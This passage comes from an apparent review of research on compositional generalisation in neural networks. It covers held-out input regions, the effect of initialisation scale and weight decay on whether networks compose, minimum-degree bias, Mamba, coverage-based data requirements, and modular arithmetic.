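| Random sample of all combinations | Monolithic | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Random sample of all combinations | Modular | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| One shape varied at a time | Monolithic | 0.85 | 40.6 |
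| One shape varied at a time | Modular | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| One shape varied at a time, with some positions missing | Modular | 0.74 | 2.64 |

With the restricted training data, the monolithic network's error was almost fifty times as large on the full set of inputs as on familiar ones, while the modular network's error less than doubled. The monolithic network would have done better by drawing the average picture every time. The random-sample results show that it could draw all the combinations when training included them.

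In the last row, Wiedemer and colleagues removed a range of horizontal positions for one shape from the training data. The overall error stayed fairly low, but the modular network failed in exactly that range. Its structure let it combine familiar parts in new ways but gave it no information about positions its module had not been trained on.

The researchers gave the modular network both its division into two modules and the rule for combining their outputs, so the experiment does not show that a network can discover either. The modules also process the shapes in parallel, whereas in g(f(x)) one function takes the other's output as its input.

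Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested a function with a clearer chain of steps. It squares two inputs, adds the squares and applies an exponential function to the total:

h(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²) / 2σ²).

The sum of squares is the intermediate value. The networks trained only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign and were tested on inputs where the signs were opposite. Every test region therefore contained familiar values of x₁ and x₂ in new combinations.

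One network processed the two inputs in separate first layers and merged them later. Its error in the missing regions was almost the same as on familiar inputs. A fully connected network of the same size had a much larger error in the missing regions, as did a third network that mixed the inputs at the start but later narrowed to the same merging point. The results were similar when the experiments used randomly chosen wave functions and removed scattered patches of the input space.

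In the modular network, the outputs of the two modules matched the curves x₁² and x₂², apart from a constant shift and scale. The network had therefore computed the parts of the intermediate value, although no training example included them.

In two or three of every 20 modular networks, the modules instead learned to make the square negative when the input was negative. If both inputs had the same sign, the two squares still added up to the right size, and the later layers could ignore the overall sign. If the signs differed, the squares partly cancelled and the answer was wrong. These networks computed an intermediate value and then applied a function to it, but both steps differed from the intended ones. Qian and colleagues excluded the five highest and five lowest errors from their average, so it does not reflect these failures.

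The noise in the paper's title was used in a separate experiment. Qian and colleagues found that noise which grows with a unit's activity can lead an ordinary network to form separate channels when its task consists of independent functions, while standard weight decay did not. The number of training examples needed for the channels to form grew exponentially with the number of functions. For the tests on missing regions, they built the modules in from the start. Those tests show that having the right modules helps, but not that a network trained with noise would form them and then fill in a missing region.

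### What a hole proves

Ordinary addition produces a hole even though it has no second function. GPT-2's hole in addition modulo 113 is therefore not evidence that it skips computing a + b before taking the remainder, because it could be getting that addition wrong.

Wiedemer and colleagues' modular network is stronger evidence for the same point. Its design forces it to compute each part and then combine them, yet it failed where values of one part were missing from training. A network can compose and still fail on values it hasn't seen, so a range test is fair only if training covers what each component needs.

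A hole shows that the network's answers depended on the removed examples, but not how. Those examples might have been useful as neighbours with similar answers, or they might have been the only ones that showed a particular digit step. Hu and colleagues similarly note that the pairs surrounding a sum may not have been the examples that mattered for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

Transformers can sometimes fill holes in the training inputs without relying on similar examples. In one of Gray's rules for rows of binary cells, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Changing any one of these three cells reverses the output, so the patterns most similar to a missing one all have the opposite output. Standard methods that predict from similarity scored 0% on the missing pattern. With multi-step training, some transformers produced the right output. Longer training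 made this much more common, with 47 of 60 longer runs succeeding on patterns that had failed in the shorter runs.

The absence of a hole is also ambiguous, because a direct solution could fill the missing region too. GPT-2 had no hole when the square was small, and the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had none with ordinary digits but still failed on longer numbers.

The leave-square-out experiments did not test the components separately, as the two-shift design would. The network's failure on the removed inputs could therefore mean either that it never learned the components or that it learned them but did not combine them.

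## Why training favours one solution over the other

When several solutions fit the training examples equally well, which one a network learns depends on other factors, such as the size of its starting weights, its structure and the patterns that are easiest to learn from the data. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this, because they varied the training settings while keeping the task the same.

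They call their tasks "anchor functions" and the operation symbols "anchors". The 2024 experiments used the same four operations as the example, but the anchors were the digits 1 to 4 instead of the letters a to d. The anchor 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8.

### A pair trained on a wrong answer

A network can answer an unseen pair correctly without composing these operations. The order of additions and subtractions doesn't affect the total, so a network that has learned (3, 4) can get (4, 3) right by giving the same answer, even if it has not learned what 3 or 4 does alone.

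This is why Zhang and colleagues trained the networks to give a false answer for (3, 4), −6 instead of −10, and left (4, 3) out of the training data. The other 14 pairs kept their correct answers. A network that copies the answer from the mirror-image pair gives −6 for (4, 3), while one that composes the functions gives −10.

The training data support both answers. Five other pairs of different anchors occur in both orders, and each pair gives the same result either way, so a network can learn that order makes no difference. The data also show what each anchor does: (3, 3) subtracts 4 and (4, 4) subtracts 16, which fits anchor 3 subtracting 2 and anchor 4 subtracting 8. A network that composes these operations has to treat (3, 4) as an exception.

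The size of the starting weights strongly influenced which answer the networks gave. Zhang and colleagues drew each weight at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

σ = 1 / d^γ,

where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is a setting they call the initialisation rate. A larger γ means smaller starting weights. In a layer with 400 inputs, σ is 0.05 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.008 when γ is 0.8.

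Networks with small starting weights tended to output −10, and those with larger ones tended to output −6. With very large starting weights, deeper networks did badly even on the trained pairs. The same trend appeared in small transformers of different depths and in the larger GPT-2 architecture.

The experiments on small transformers used nine learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. The highest accuracy was kept for each of the two answers, then averaged over three random starts. The results therefore show what networks can learn at each setting, which may differ from what they learn in a typical run.

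### The three phases

In their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues left out both (3, 4) and (4, 3). As they reduced the starting weights of a ten-layer GPT-2 design, the three kinds of network appeared as successive phases. The values of γ below are examples from their smaller two-layer networks, and the third column gives σ for a layer with 400 inputs.

| Phase | Example γ | σ | New sequences with trained pairs | Unseen pairs |
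|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Poor | Poor |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Good | Poor |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.008 | Good | Good |

In Phase 2, networks with smaller starting weights usually gave the same answer to (3, 4) and (4, 3), although it was often wrong, whereas networks with larger starting weights often gave different answers, as if each ordered pair were a separate function.

Weight decay had a similar effect to small starting weights. It adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, and increasing λ moved networks towards phase 3. Within the range tested, higher learning rates also made composition more common in a three-layer transformer from the 2024 experiments.

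Good results on trained pairs may be weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear in the table. According to the appendices of both papers, each operand in the test sequences is in a position where that number was never the operand during training. But the number could still appear in training with the same pair at another position. A network could therefore pass the test by memorising an answer for every number with every pair, about 800 entries if it ignores order, and learning to ignore position and the irrelevant numbers.

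### What differs inside the networks

A network can answer (4, 3) correctly without computing f(x). It could first add the two operations, giving −10, and then add that total to the input. For an input of 50, this would give 40 without producing the intermediate value, 42.

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that inputs with the same f(x) look similar inside networks that compose. They blocked the attention that carried information about the second anchor, so that the output depended only on the number and the first anchor. They then compared inputs such as 50 with anchor 4 and 44 with anchor 3, which both give 42. The test is suggestive, but a network that adds the two operations together first might also pass, because masking one operation would leave only the number and the other operation.

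The 2024 paper includes a stronger check. In a two-layer network that composed the functions, the internal state at the first anchor's position reflected f(x). Information in these transformers moves only from left to right, so nothing from the second anchor could have reached that position. The network had therefore computed the first step separately.

It is less clear how the network used the result. The first layer moved the number to both anchors' positions, and the second layer moved the information from those positions to the last token. The network may have applied the second operation to f(x), or it may have merged two partial results, which also works when every operation is an addition or subtraction. Operations whose order matters would make a better test.

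In the networks that copied the mirror image, by contrast, the first layer combined the two anchors and the second layer brought in the number. After the first layer, (3, 4) and (4, 3) had almost the same internal state, which explains why they received the same answer.

Networks that learned the composition also had many neurons whose incoming weights pointed in a few shared directions, so groups of neurons did nearly the same job. Zhang and colleagues call this condensation. It was much weaker in networks that failed on unseen pairs.

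They also measured the stable rank of a weight matrix from the first attention layer. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. If those amounts are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with s₁ the largest, then

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁².

A matrix that stretches equally in four directions has a stable rank of 4. If it stretches by 10, 1, 1 and 1 instead, the stable rank is 1.03, because one direction dominates. The measured stable rank fell from phase 1 to phase 3, so the networks that learned the composition had the simplest matrices by this measure.

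These networks' internal representations of the numbers were also more orderly, forming a regular pattern with steps of 3 and 4 that may come from the differences between the four operations. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) found a similar order among the anchors in a simplified model with small starting weights, where anchors with closer values had more similar representations.

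These measurements show that simpler weights accompany composition, but not that they cause it. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for the starting weights and weight decay, because the researchers set those directly.

### How many rules each solution needs

Zhang and colleagues attribute the phases to how much each solution has to store. Composition requires storing four rules, a direct solution that ignores order requires ten, and pointwise memorisation requires every training example.

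A network with small starting weights can compute very little at first, and its weights must grow before it can fit the data. In the 2024 experiments, the token representations first grew mainly in one direction, then in others, and stopped becoming more complex once the network fitted the data. Such a network is likely to reach a solution with few rules before one with many. A network with large starting weights already computes a wide range of random functions, so it can fit the examples with small adjustments and may never learn what they have in common.

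The false answer for (3, 4) adds an exception to the compositional solution, which then needs five rules. The direct solution still needs ten, because it can store −6 as easily as −10. Composition is still simpler by this count, which agrees with what the networks with small starting weights learned.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation in 2025 by giving false answers to more of the pairs, always using the same false answer for both orders of a pair. If up to six combinations break the rule, a compositional solution needs as many as ten rules, the same number as the direct solution. Training should therefore take longer for networks that tend to compose, but not for those that store each pair separately.

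The results matched the prediction. With γ at 0.8, training took longer as the number of exceptions grew, but with γ at 0.5 it took about the same time however many there were. When only (1, 2) and (2, 1) had false answers, networks with small starting weights were also slow to learn (1, 1) and (2, 2), although those answers were correct, as we would expect if the pairs share the rules for anchors 1 and 2.

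### The lowest-degree function that fits

The simpler solution isn't always the composition. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies a different kind of simplicity, low degree, in functions whose inputs are all 1 or −1. Any such function can be written as a sum of products of its inputs, with each product multiplied by a constant. The function's degree is the largest number of inputs in any one product.

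Suppose the true function is x₀x₁, but the training data never includes the case where both inputs are −1. A lower-degree function fits the remaining cases.

| x₀ | x₁ | In training? | True answer, x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −3 |

The product has degree 2 and the sum has degree 1. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on this task with 13 irrelevant inputs added, and it learned a function very close to the sum. They call this tendency to learn lower-degree functions the minimum-degree bias. Among all the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree function has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, then on those of the next degree down, and so on.

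This bias could explain the errors in Li's experiment with three binary digits. If we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, comparing two digits is the same as multiplying them, so the composite function is x₁x₂x₃. Li held out the inputs in which the first digit was 1 and the third was 0. The minimum-degree function that fits the other six inputs is

x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₂x₃,

which has degree 2 instead of 3. On the held-out inputs, x₁ is −1 and x₃ is 1, so the function gives 3x₂. If the sign determines the answer, this repeats the second digit, the same error that Li's ordinary network made in all 25 runs. Other shortcuts would produce the same error, so the match is not proof that the network learned this function.

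A network can also miss the effect of an input that never changes in training. If x₀ is always 1, then x₀x₁ equals x₁, and the lower-degree function leaves out x₀. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree function never depends on an input that stayed fixed in training. The minimum-degree function therefore fails on the full range whenever the true function depends on that input.

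For some simple linear networks, Abbe and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights make this bias stronger. If an input is always 1, its contribution to the output is a constant. The network can learn that constant through a single number added at the last layer, and with small starting weights this number changes much faster than the others early in training. By the time the other weights have grown, this number already accounts for most of the fixed input's contribution.

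Small starting weights favoured the four separate rules in Zhang and colleagues' task, but in these linear networks they favour a function that ignores part of the true rule. In both cases they favour a solution that the network can build early, whether or not it is compositional.

The minimum-degree bias has exceptions. It was only partial in feed-forward networks with four hidden layers, and large learning rates could weaken it. It could also disappear when there were few irrelevant inputs. A transformer almost recovered the product of four inputs, one of them fixed in training, when the task had no other inputs. When Abbe and colleagues added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the lower-degree function instead. In another experiment, they restricted attention to earlier tokens, as most language models do, and removed information about token positions. In two of eight arrangements, the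 network then learned a roughly equal mixture of the true function and the lower-degree one.

### When the parts are simpler than the whole

We can compare these cases by asking which solution gives the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed where the rule is wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses this idea to predict when networks abandon a simple shortcut. A more complex rule gives a shorter description only when the training set is large enough that the rule shortens the corrections by more than its own extra length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed solutions in the predicted order.

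In the two-shift example with inputs from 0 to 6, copying the input is a very short rule that makes no errors, so more examples from the same range can't make training favour the compositional solution. When f and g wrap at the same number, the composite is a single shift, so even training on the full range doesn't favour learning two shifts over one.

When many composites share the same parts, learning the parts takes fewer rules than learning each composite separately. With n operations applied in pairs, a compositional solution needs n rules, while a direct solution that ignores order needs n(n + 1)/2. For four operations this is 4 rules against 10, and for twenty it is 20 against 210. The count is only a rough guide, since a compositional network must also learn to pass results from one step to the next, and some rules are harder to learn than others.

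A stronger preference for simplicity should therefore help when the parts are simpler than the whole. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that training a series of networks, each on the outputs of the one before, strengthened this preference and improved generalisation to new combinations in several tasks. The same method could make generalisation worse in the two-shift example, where copying is simpler.

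### Why Mamba rarely copies the mirror image

A network's structure can matter as much as the number of rules. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the false answer for (3, 4) on Mamba, a type of network that does not use standard attention. In Mamba, a convolution first mixes each token with the three before it, giving each position a different weight. A state-space module then carries information along the sequence.

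With small starting weights, Mamba composed in almost every setting that Chen and colleagues tried. With large ones, it gave neither the composed answer nor the mirror-image answer. Unlike the transformer, it did not reliably give the mirror-image answer in any range of starting weights.

The convolution was responsible. It mixes four tokens at a time, enough to cover the number and its two anchors, which are adjacent. When Chen and colleagues blocked the state-space module from passing on information about these three tokens, the answers hardly changed. When they replaced the states after the convolution with those from a (4, 3) sequence, the model gave the answer for (4, 3) for almost every other pair.

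Because the convolution weights each position differently, the rest of the network receives different inputs for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and what it learns about one may not transfer to the other. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with a task in which mirror-image pairs always shared an answer that did not come from combining single operations. Mamba learned (3, 4) perfectly but failed on the unseen (4, 3).

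They then set all the convolution's weights to 1, and the network switched to copying the mirror image in the original task. This shows that the unequal weights caused the preference. But equal weights also remove much of the information about order, because a plain sum is the same whichever anchor comes first. The change may therefore have made the two pairs hard to distinguish.

Mamba therefore succeeds on (4, 3) partly because it has difficulty learning the competing solution. This difficulty would be a disadvantage in a task where order really makes no difference. Chen and colleagues also added a convolution to a transformer, but their description is inconsistent about which solution it learned.

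### Skills learned in reverse or in parallel

Rule counts and structure help predict which solution training will reach, but not the order in which a network learns the parts. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) tracked that order in small transformers learning arithmetic. People usually add the units column first because its carry affects the tens, but the networks trained to add four numbers from 0 to 999 learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

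Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. If the first of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be large, so its thousands digit is easier to guess. But the first number's last digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers could end in anything.

The units digits become informative once the network has some information about the carry. For example, if the units column adds up to at least 30 and one of its digits is 3, the other three must all be 9s, and the total must end in 0. In the experiments, the training error fell sharply when the networks' predictions began to match these correlations.

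To test the explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits. When the answers were written backwards, the same happened even with correct answers if errors in the thousands digit did not count towards the training error. This suggests that learning the highest digit prepares the network to learn the others. With the answers in the usual order, randomising the hundreds digit slowed the learning of the tens and units about fivefold but did not prevent it.

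The order differed on other tasks. When the networks multiplied a long number by a single digit, they learned the digits at both ends of the answer before those in the middle. When they sorted four numbers, they learned to compare the digits in different places at about the same time, although a digit should matter only if all the digits before it are equal.

These skills could interfere with each other. When sorting 6589 and 6682, a network might swap their last digits and output 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the input. Errors that mixed digits from different numbers were more common when two digit positions implied opposite orders, as the hundreds and units do here, than when they agreed (6.6% against 3.6%).

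The results show that a network can begin by learning whatever part of the final answer is easiest to predict, instead of learning the steps of a composite function in order. We can't tell from the order of learning alone which solution the network ends up with, because it could learn the highest digit first and still learn to handle carries correctly later.

A restricted range can make shortcuts easier to find by creating new correlations. Over all four inputs in the x₀x₁ example, neither x₀ nor x₁ alone gives any information about the product. If training leaves out the case where both are −1, the product is always −1 when x₀ is −1. A network that learns from such correlations will find a pattern that holds throughout the training range but fails outside it.

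### Larger models and less artificial data

Zhang and colleagues also compared training settings on several established benchmarks. In SCAN, a network must turn short commands into sequences of actions. It learned "turn left" only as a separate command, then had to use it within longer ones. In COGS, a network must produce the logical structure of English sentences. On both benchmarks, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better on the new combinations. On COGS, the gap remained even when both groups of networks scored over 99% on familiar kinds of sentence.

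On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay at first took longer to fit the data as the training set grew, then took less time as it grew further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks memorised small training sets and switched to learning the rules when there was too much to memorise. They did not check this by examining the networks' internal computations. In these three comparisons they changed the starting weights and weight decay together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

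The same group found a similar effect in a small image generator. After training on four of the eight combinations of size, colour and shape, it drew a triangle when prompted for a small red circle, but it drew a circle when training began with smaller weights. The effect also appeared when they fine-tuned the published GPT-2 on addition, so it isn't limited to networks trained from random weights.

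The evidence from ordinary text is less direct, because better predictions of the next token could have causes other than better composition. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 40 billion tokens of code, and another on a mixture of code and Wikipedia. Smaller starting weights led to better predictions in both cases, after about 2 billion tokens with code alone but only after about 30 billion with the mixture. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) found that adjusting γ and weight decay improved language models across a range of model and data sizes. Zhang and colleagues warn that settings that favour composition may make it harder for a model to memorise facts.

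Zhao and colleagues found that size alone did not change the order in which networks learned the digits of a sum. Transformers with 100 million weights still learned the leading digit first, as did Pythia-1B, a billion-weight language model already trained on general text.

They also tested ten open language models on school arithmetic problems lengthened with one to six extra clauses, each adding a number to the total. Accuracy fell in all ten as the problems grew longer, and a common error was to leave out a number or count it twice. These errors resemble the mixing errors in sorting, but the researchers did not show that the two have the same cause. The models had at most about 9 billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

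## How much the training data must overlap before the parts can be inferred

Training settings can only favour a compositional solution if the examples contain some evidence of the parts. Chang and colleagues measured this evidence in tasks where a network can learn about the first function only by noticing that different inputs have the same effect. Their main task has three inputs:

h(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

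A courier might use the sender's and recipient's towns to determine a delivery zone, then use the zone and the parcel's weight to determine the price. Someone who sees only towns, weights and prices is not told the zones. But if two routes cost the same at every weight for which both prices are known, they are probably in the same zone, so a known price for one can fill in a missing price for the other.

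Chang and colleagues call two fragments of input functionally k-equivalent if the training data contains both in at least k shared contexts and their outputs match in every shared context. In the example below, the fragments are routes, the contexts are weights, and the prices are invented.

| Route | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | – | – | ? |
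| B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | – |
| C | – | – | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| D | 5 | – | – | – | 20 |

Suppose k is 2. Routes A and B are equivalent because they match at weights 1 and 2, and B and C are equivalent because they match at weights 3 and 4. A and C have no weight in common, but B connects them, so the missing price for A at weight 5 should be 15.

In the substitution graph, each possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage consists of the training examples and every input that a chain of lines connects to one of them. Here the 2-coverage contains 17 of the 20 inputs, all except the three missing prices for D.

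If k is 1, a single match is enough, so D becomes equivalent to A and B. The price for A at weight 5 could then be 15, through B and C, or 20, through D.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025, first version) states that a learner that relies only on these substitutions therefore can't generalise reliably outside the coverage. Coverage depends on the data, not the network, so researchers can calculate it before training.

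### Why one shared context is not enough

To remove other clues, Chang and colleagues made f₁ and f₂ random tables over 50 symbols, so that no entry gave information about another. They made 70% of each table available for training, then trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 examples drawn from the roughly 61,000 inputs that use only those entries. Each available pair (x₁, x₂) therefore appeared in about six examples.

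One test used inputs that needed at least one table entry missing from training. Accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long training lasted. This result follows from the design, because nobody can predict a missing entry in a random table. It confirms that the task had no other clues, but it doesn't reveal a weakness of transformers.

The other test used new inputs whose table entries had both occurred in training. With 5,000 training examples, all of these inputs were within the 1-coverage, so a learner that needed only one shared context could have answered them all. A network trained on 10,000 examples still did not answer them all correctly. Chang and colleagues sorted the inputs by the highest k at which they remained within coverage, and found that accuracy rose with k. Accuracy on inputs with little evidence improved late, even in a run of 50,000 passes through the data.

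Coincidental matches are one likely reason. Two random pairs have the same intermediate value about one time in 50. Pairs with different intermediate values still give the same output in a particular context about one time in 50. So if two pairs match in the only context they share, the odds are about even that they have the same intermediate value. If they match in two contexts, the odds rise to about 50 to 1.

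The results don't completely separate the effect of shared contexts from that of repetition, because a pair that occurs more often in training also tends to share more contexts with others. In ordinary text, rare combinations would have both less repetition and fewer shared contexts. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models struggle with them.

### How the data requirement grows

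A larger set of symbols requires more examples. For a task with n symbols and a learner that needs k shared contexts, Chang and colleagues prove that full coverage requires a training set of about

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 when k is 1 and 2.25 when k is 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases.

The exponent comes from counting the links between pairs that have the same intermediate value:

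- There are n³ possible inputs, so each one is in the training set with probability p ≈ N/n³.
- Two pairs both occur in a given context with probability p². With n contexts, they share np² contexts on average.
- When np² is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k.
- About n pairs lead to each intermediate value, so each pair has roughly n(np²)^k direct links to others in its group.
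- For chains of links to connect the whole group, this number must be at least about 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. That requires p ≈ n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives N.

The full proof uses known results about random graphs. When k is at least 2, Chang and colleagues also prove that a smaller training set is not enough, provided that no two intermediate values give matching outputs in k or more contexts.

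When k is 2, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the required examples by about 4.8 and the possible inputs by 8. As the task grows, the network therefore needs many more examples, but they make up a smaller share of the possible inputs.

To test the theorem, the researchers trained GPT-2 networks of three sizes on tasks with 50 to 200 symbols. They looked for the smallest training set that brought accuracy on new inputs above 99% no later than 100 passes after the network had fitted its training data. The table gives the exponents they measured. The theorem covers only the first task. In the second, a third function combines the results of two separate first steps, and the last has three steps in a row.

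| Weights in the network | Two steps | Two parallel first steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

All three exponents for the two-step task are between 2 and 2.5, as the theorem predicts. A small Mamba network also gave an exponent in this range, although the researchers tested it only up to 100 symbols because training became unstable beyond that.

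The measurements are too rough to show which value of k best describes the networks. For each required training set size, Chang and colleagues checked only that a set three-quarters as large was too small. Over a fourfold range in the number of symbols, that uncertainty could shift an exponent by about 0.2. It is clearer that the data requirement for the two-step task grew no more slowly for a network about 20 times larger.

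Halving the learning rate or cutting weight decay to a tenth also made little difference. Weight decay mattered a great deal in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but they used only four operations, and each appeared in many pairs. Training settings may matter more when the data contain plenty of evidence about the parts. Chang and colleagues did not vary the size of the starting weights, so the comparison is incomplete.

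Adding examples helps most when they put familiar fragments in new contexts. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found a similar effect in image models. When they varied the amount of data separately from its diversity, greater diversity, rather than more data, improved generalisation to new combinations.

Other kinds of random structure lead to different formulas. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) used artificial data with several levels of random rules, in which each feature has m interchangeable versions. With c classes and L levels, deep networks needed about c × m^L training examples, so each extra level multiplied that number by m.

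### When one input affects the output in two ways

Suppose that the recipient's town helps to determine the zone but also adds a local tax. The formula becomes

h(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃).

Two routes in the same zone may now have different prices because they end in different towns, so they are interchangeable only if they also have the same destination. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because x₂ reaches the output by two paths.

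Path ambiguity removes most of the evidence needed for substitution. With 50 symbols, about 50 pairs lead to each intermediate value, and in the original task they are all interchangeable. If interchangeable pairs must also share x₂, each pair has only about one partner on average.

GPT-2 learned the original task with about 20,000 examples. It did not fully learn the path-ambiguous task even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available inputs. The GPT-2 version with 1.5 billion weights did no better, and Mamba failed similarly.

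After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96% accuracy on new inputs. But its internal states for two pairs with the same intermediate value were similar only if the pairs also had the same x₂. The network had formed a separate representation of the intermediate value for each x₂, instead of one for all of them.

Chang and colleagues also found that training networks to write the intermediate values before the answer greatly reduced the data needed for longer chains. In the three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps had almost the same exponent. The researchers think this happens because writing out the values turns a long chain into a series of single steps.

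Written steps also improved accuracy on the path-ambiguous task, but accuracy stayed below 100% under conditions where the original task reached 100%. The internal states still depended partly on x₂. Some dependence is necessary because the second function uses x₂, but the network had not separated that information from the intermediate value.

### A condition that guarantees composition

Coverage describes what the training data allow a learner to infer. Li's theorem adds requirements for the network. Li checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

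The network must first have the same structure as a correct method for the task, with the same steps connected in the same way. Its internal values must also match the true intermediate values one to one on the training data. Li divides this into two conditions: different intermediate values must not share an internal value, and each intermediate value must have only one.

If a network meets these conditions and gets every training example right, it will also get new inputs right, provided that the inputs to each step occurred somewhere in training. The proof takes the steps in order. The first step receives an input that occurred in training, so it produces an internal value that also occurred in training. Because the match is one to one, the next step also receives a combination that occurred in training, and the same reasoning applies to each later step until the answer.

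Li's experiment with three binary digits shows why the one-to-one match matters. Each step compares two digits with an operation called XOR. The table groups the examples by their first two digits.

| First two digits | Answer if the third digit is 0 | Answer if the third digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 (held out) | 0 |
| 11 | 0 (held out) | 1 |

The pairs 01 and 10 both give 0 when the third digit is 1. Treating them as interchangeable gives the right answer for 100, which is 1, and treating 00 and 11 as interchangeable gives the right answer for 110, so both held-out inputs are within the 1-coverage. The ordinary network still got them wrong in every run, so coverage doesn't guarantee correct predictions when only one shared context shows that two pairs are interchangeable.

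Li's network with two built-in steps reached 100% accuracy on the held-out inputs when all three conditions were met. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy to zero.

Li removed 001 and 011 from training to break the second condition. The top two rows of the table then have no context in common with the bottom two, so the training data doesn't show that 01 and 10 are interchangeable. A rule that copies the second digit also fits the four remaining examples.

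To break the third, Li left the structure and the data unchanged but stopped adding noise to the internal value and penalising its size. Without the noise and the penalty, the network can fit the training examples while keeping different internal values for 01 and 10. Its second step would then never have received the value for 10 together with a third digit of 0.

Li presents the conditions as necessary and sufficient, but the proof of necessity is less informative. It assumes that a network can't provably generalise unless every input to each of its steps occurred in training. It then uses the successful network's own computation as the correct structure, so the network matches that structure automatically. The result doesn't show that a network must use the steps its designer intended.

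The guarantee also requires someone to build the right structure into the network. Li regards this knowledge as the main bottleneck.

### Why modular arithmetic can escape the limit

In modular addition, adding two different numbers to the same third number always gives different results. No number can therefore replace another, so the coverage for x + y contains only the training examples. A network that correctly answers even one new sum, other than by luck, has generalised beyond that coverage. Small networks often answer nearly all new sums correctly when the test sums are a random sample.

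Chang and colleagues explain this by dividing generalisation into three kinds. The first substitutes equivalent fragments for one another. The second uses properties that hold for all of a function's inputs, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. The third reuses one operation in several steps. They designed their random tables to allow only the first kind, whereas repeated modular addition allows the other two.

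These properties make the table much easier to complete. A random table over 50 symbols has 2,500 unrelated entries. But someone who knows how to add 0 and 1 to any number, and that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, can work out all 2,500 sums modulo 50.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested whether networks learn such properties. They trained networks on six modular operations and measured how much their predictions changed when, for example, 3 + 5 became 5 + 3. The networks first fitted the training data. Their predictions then became more consistent and, at about the same time, more accurate on new inputs.

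That match in timing is partly a matter of definition, because a network that gets every sum right must give the same answer in both orders. The researchers' other experiment, which added a penalty for inconsistent predictions, is stronger evidence. With the penalty, the networks generalised sooner, up to about 100 times sooner in runs without weight decay. But the penalty also gives the network information about the operation, so the experiment shows that these properties are useful without proving that ordinary training depends on them.

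A single overlapping example can also be far more useful when the data has structure. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained simple linear networks on facts about entities and the relations between them. The networks learned a position for each entity and a movement for each relation, and that movement was the same for every entity. Following relation x and then y always led to the same place as following a third relation, z.

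In one experiment, the training facts for z involved different entities from the paths through x and y, so the data did not show how the three relations were connected. Rydel then added one z fact that joined the two ends of a known path. Networks trained with this fact correctly predicted between 77% and 100% of the withheld z facts, depending on their depth, compared with 3% to 11% for networks that continued training without it. One fact was enough because it determined the movement that all the z facts shared, whereas an extra entry in a random table does not help predict the others.

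A function's algebraic structure doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Hu and colleagues' networks failed on missing sums in modular addition when a square of them was left out of the training data. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks learn some modular functions easily, learn others only with a lot of data and training, and can't learn some at all, at least with the designs tested so far.

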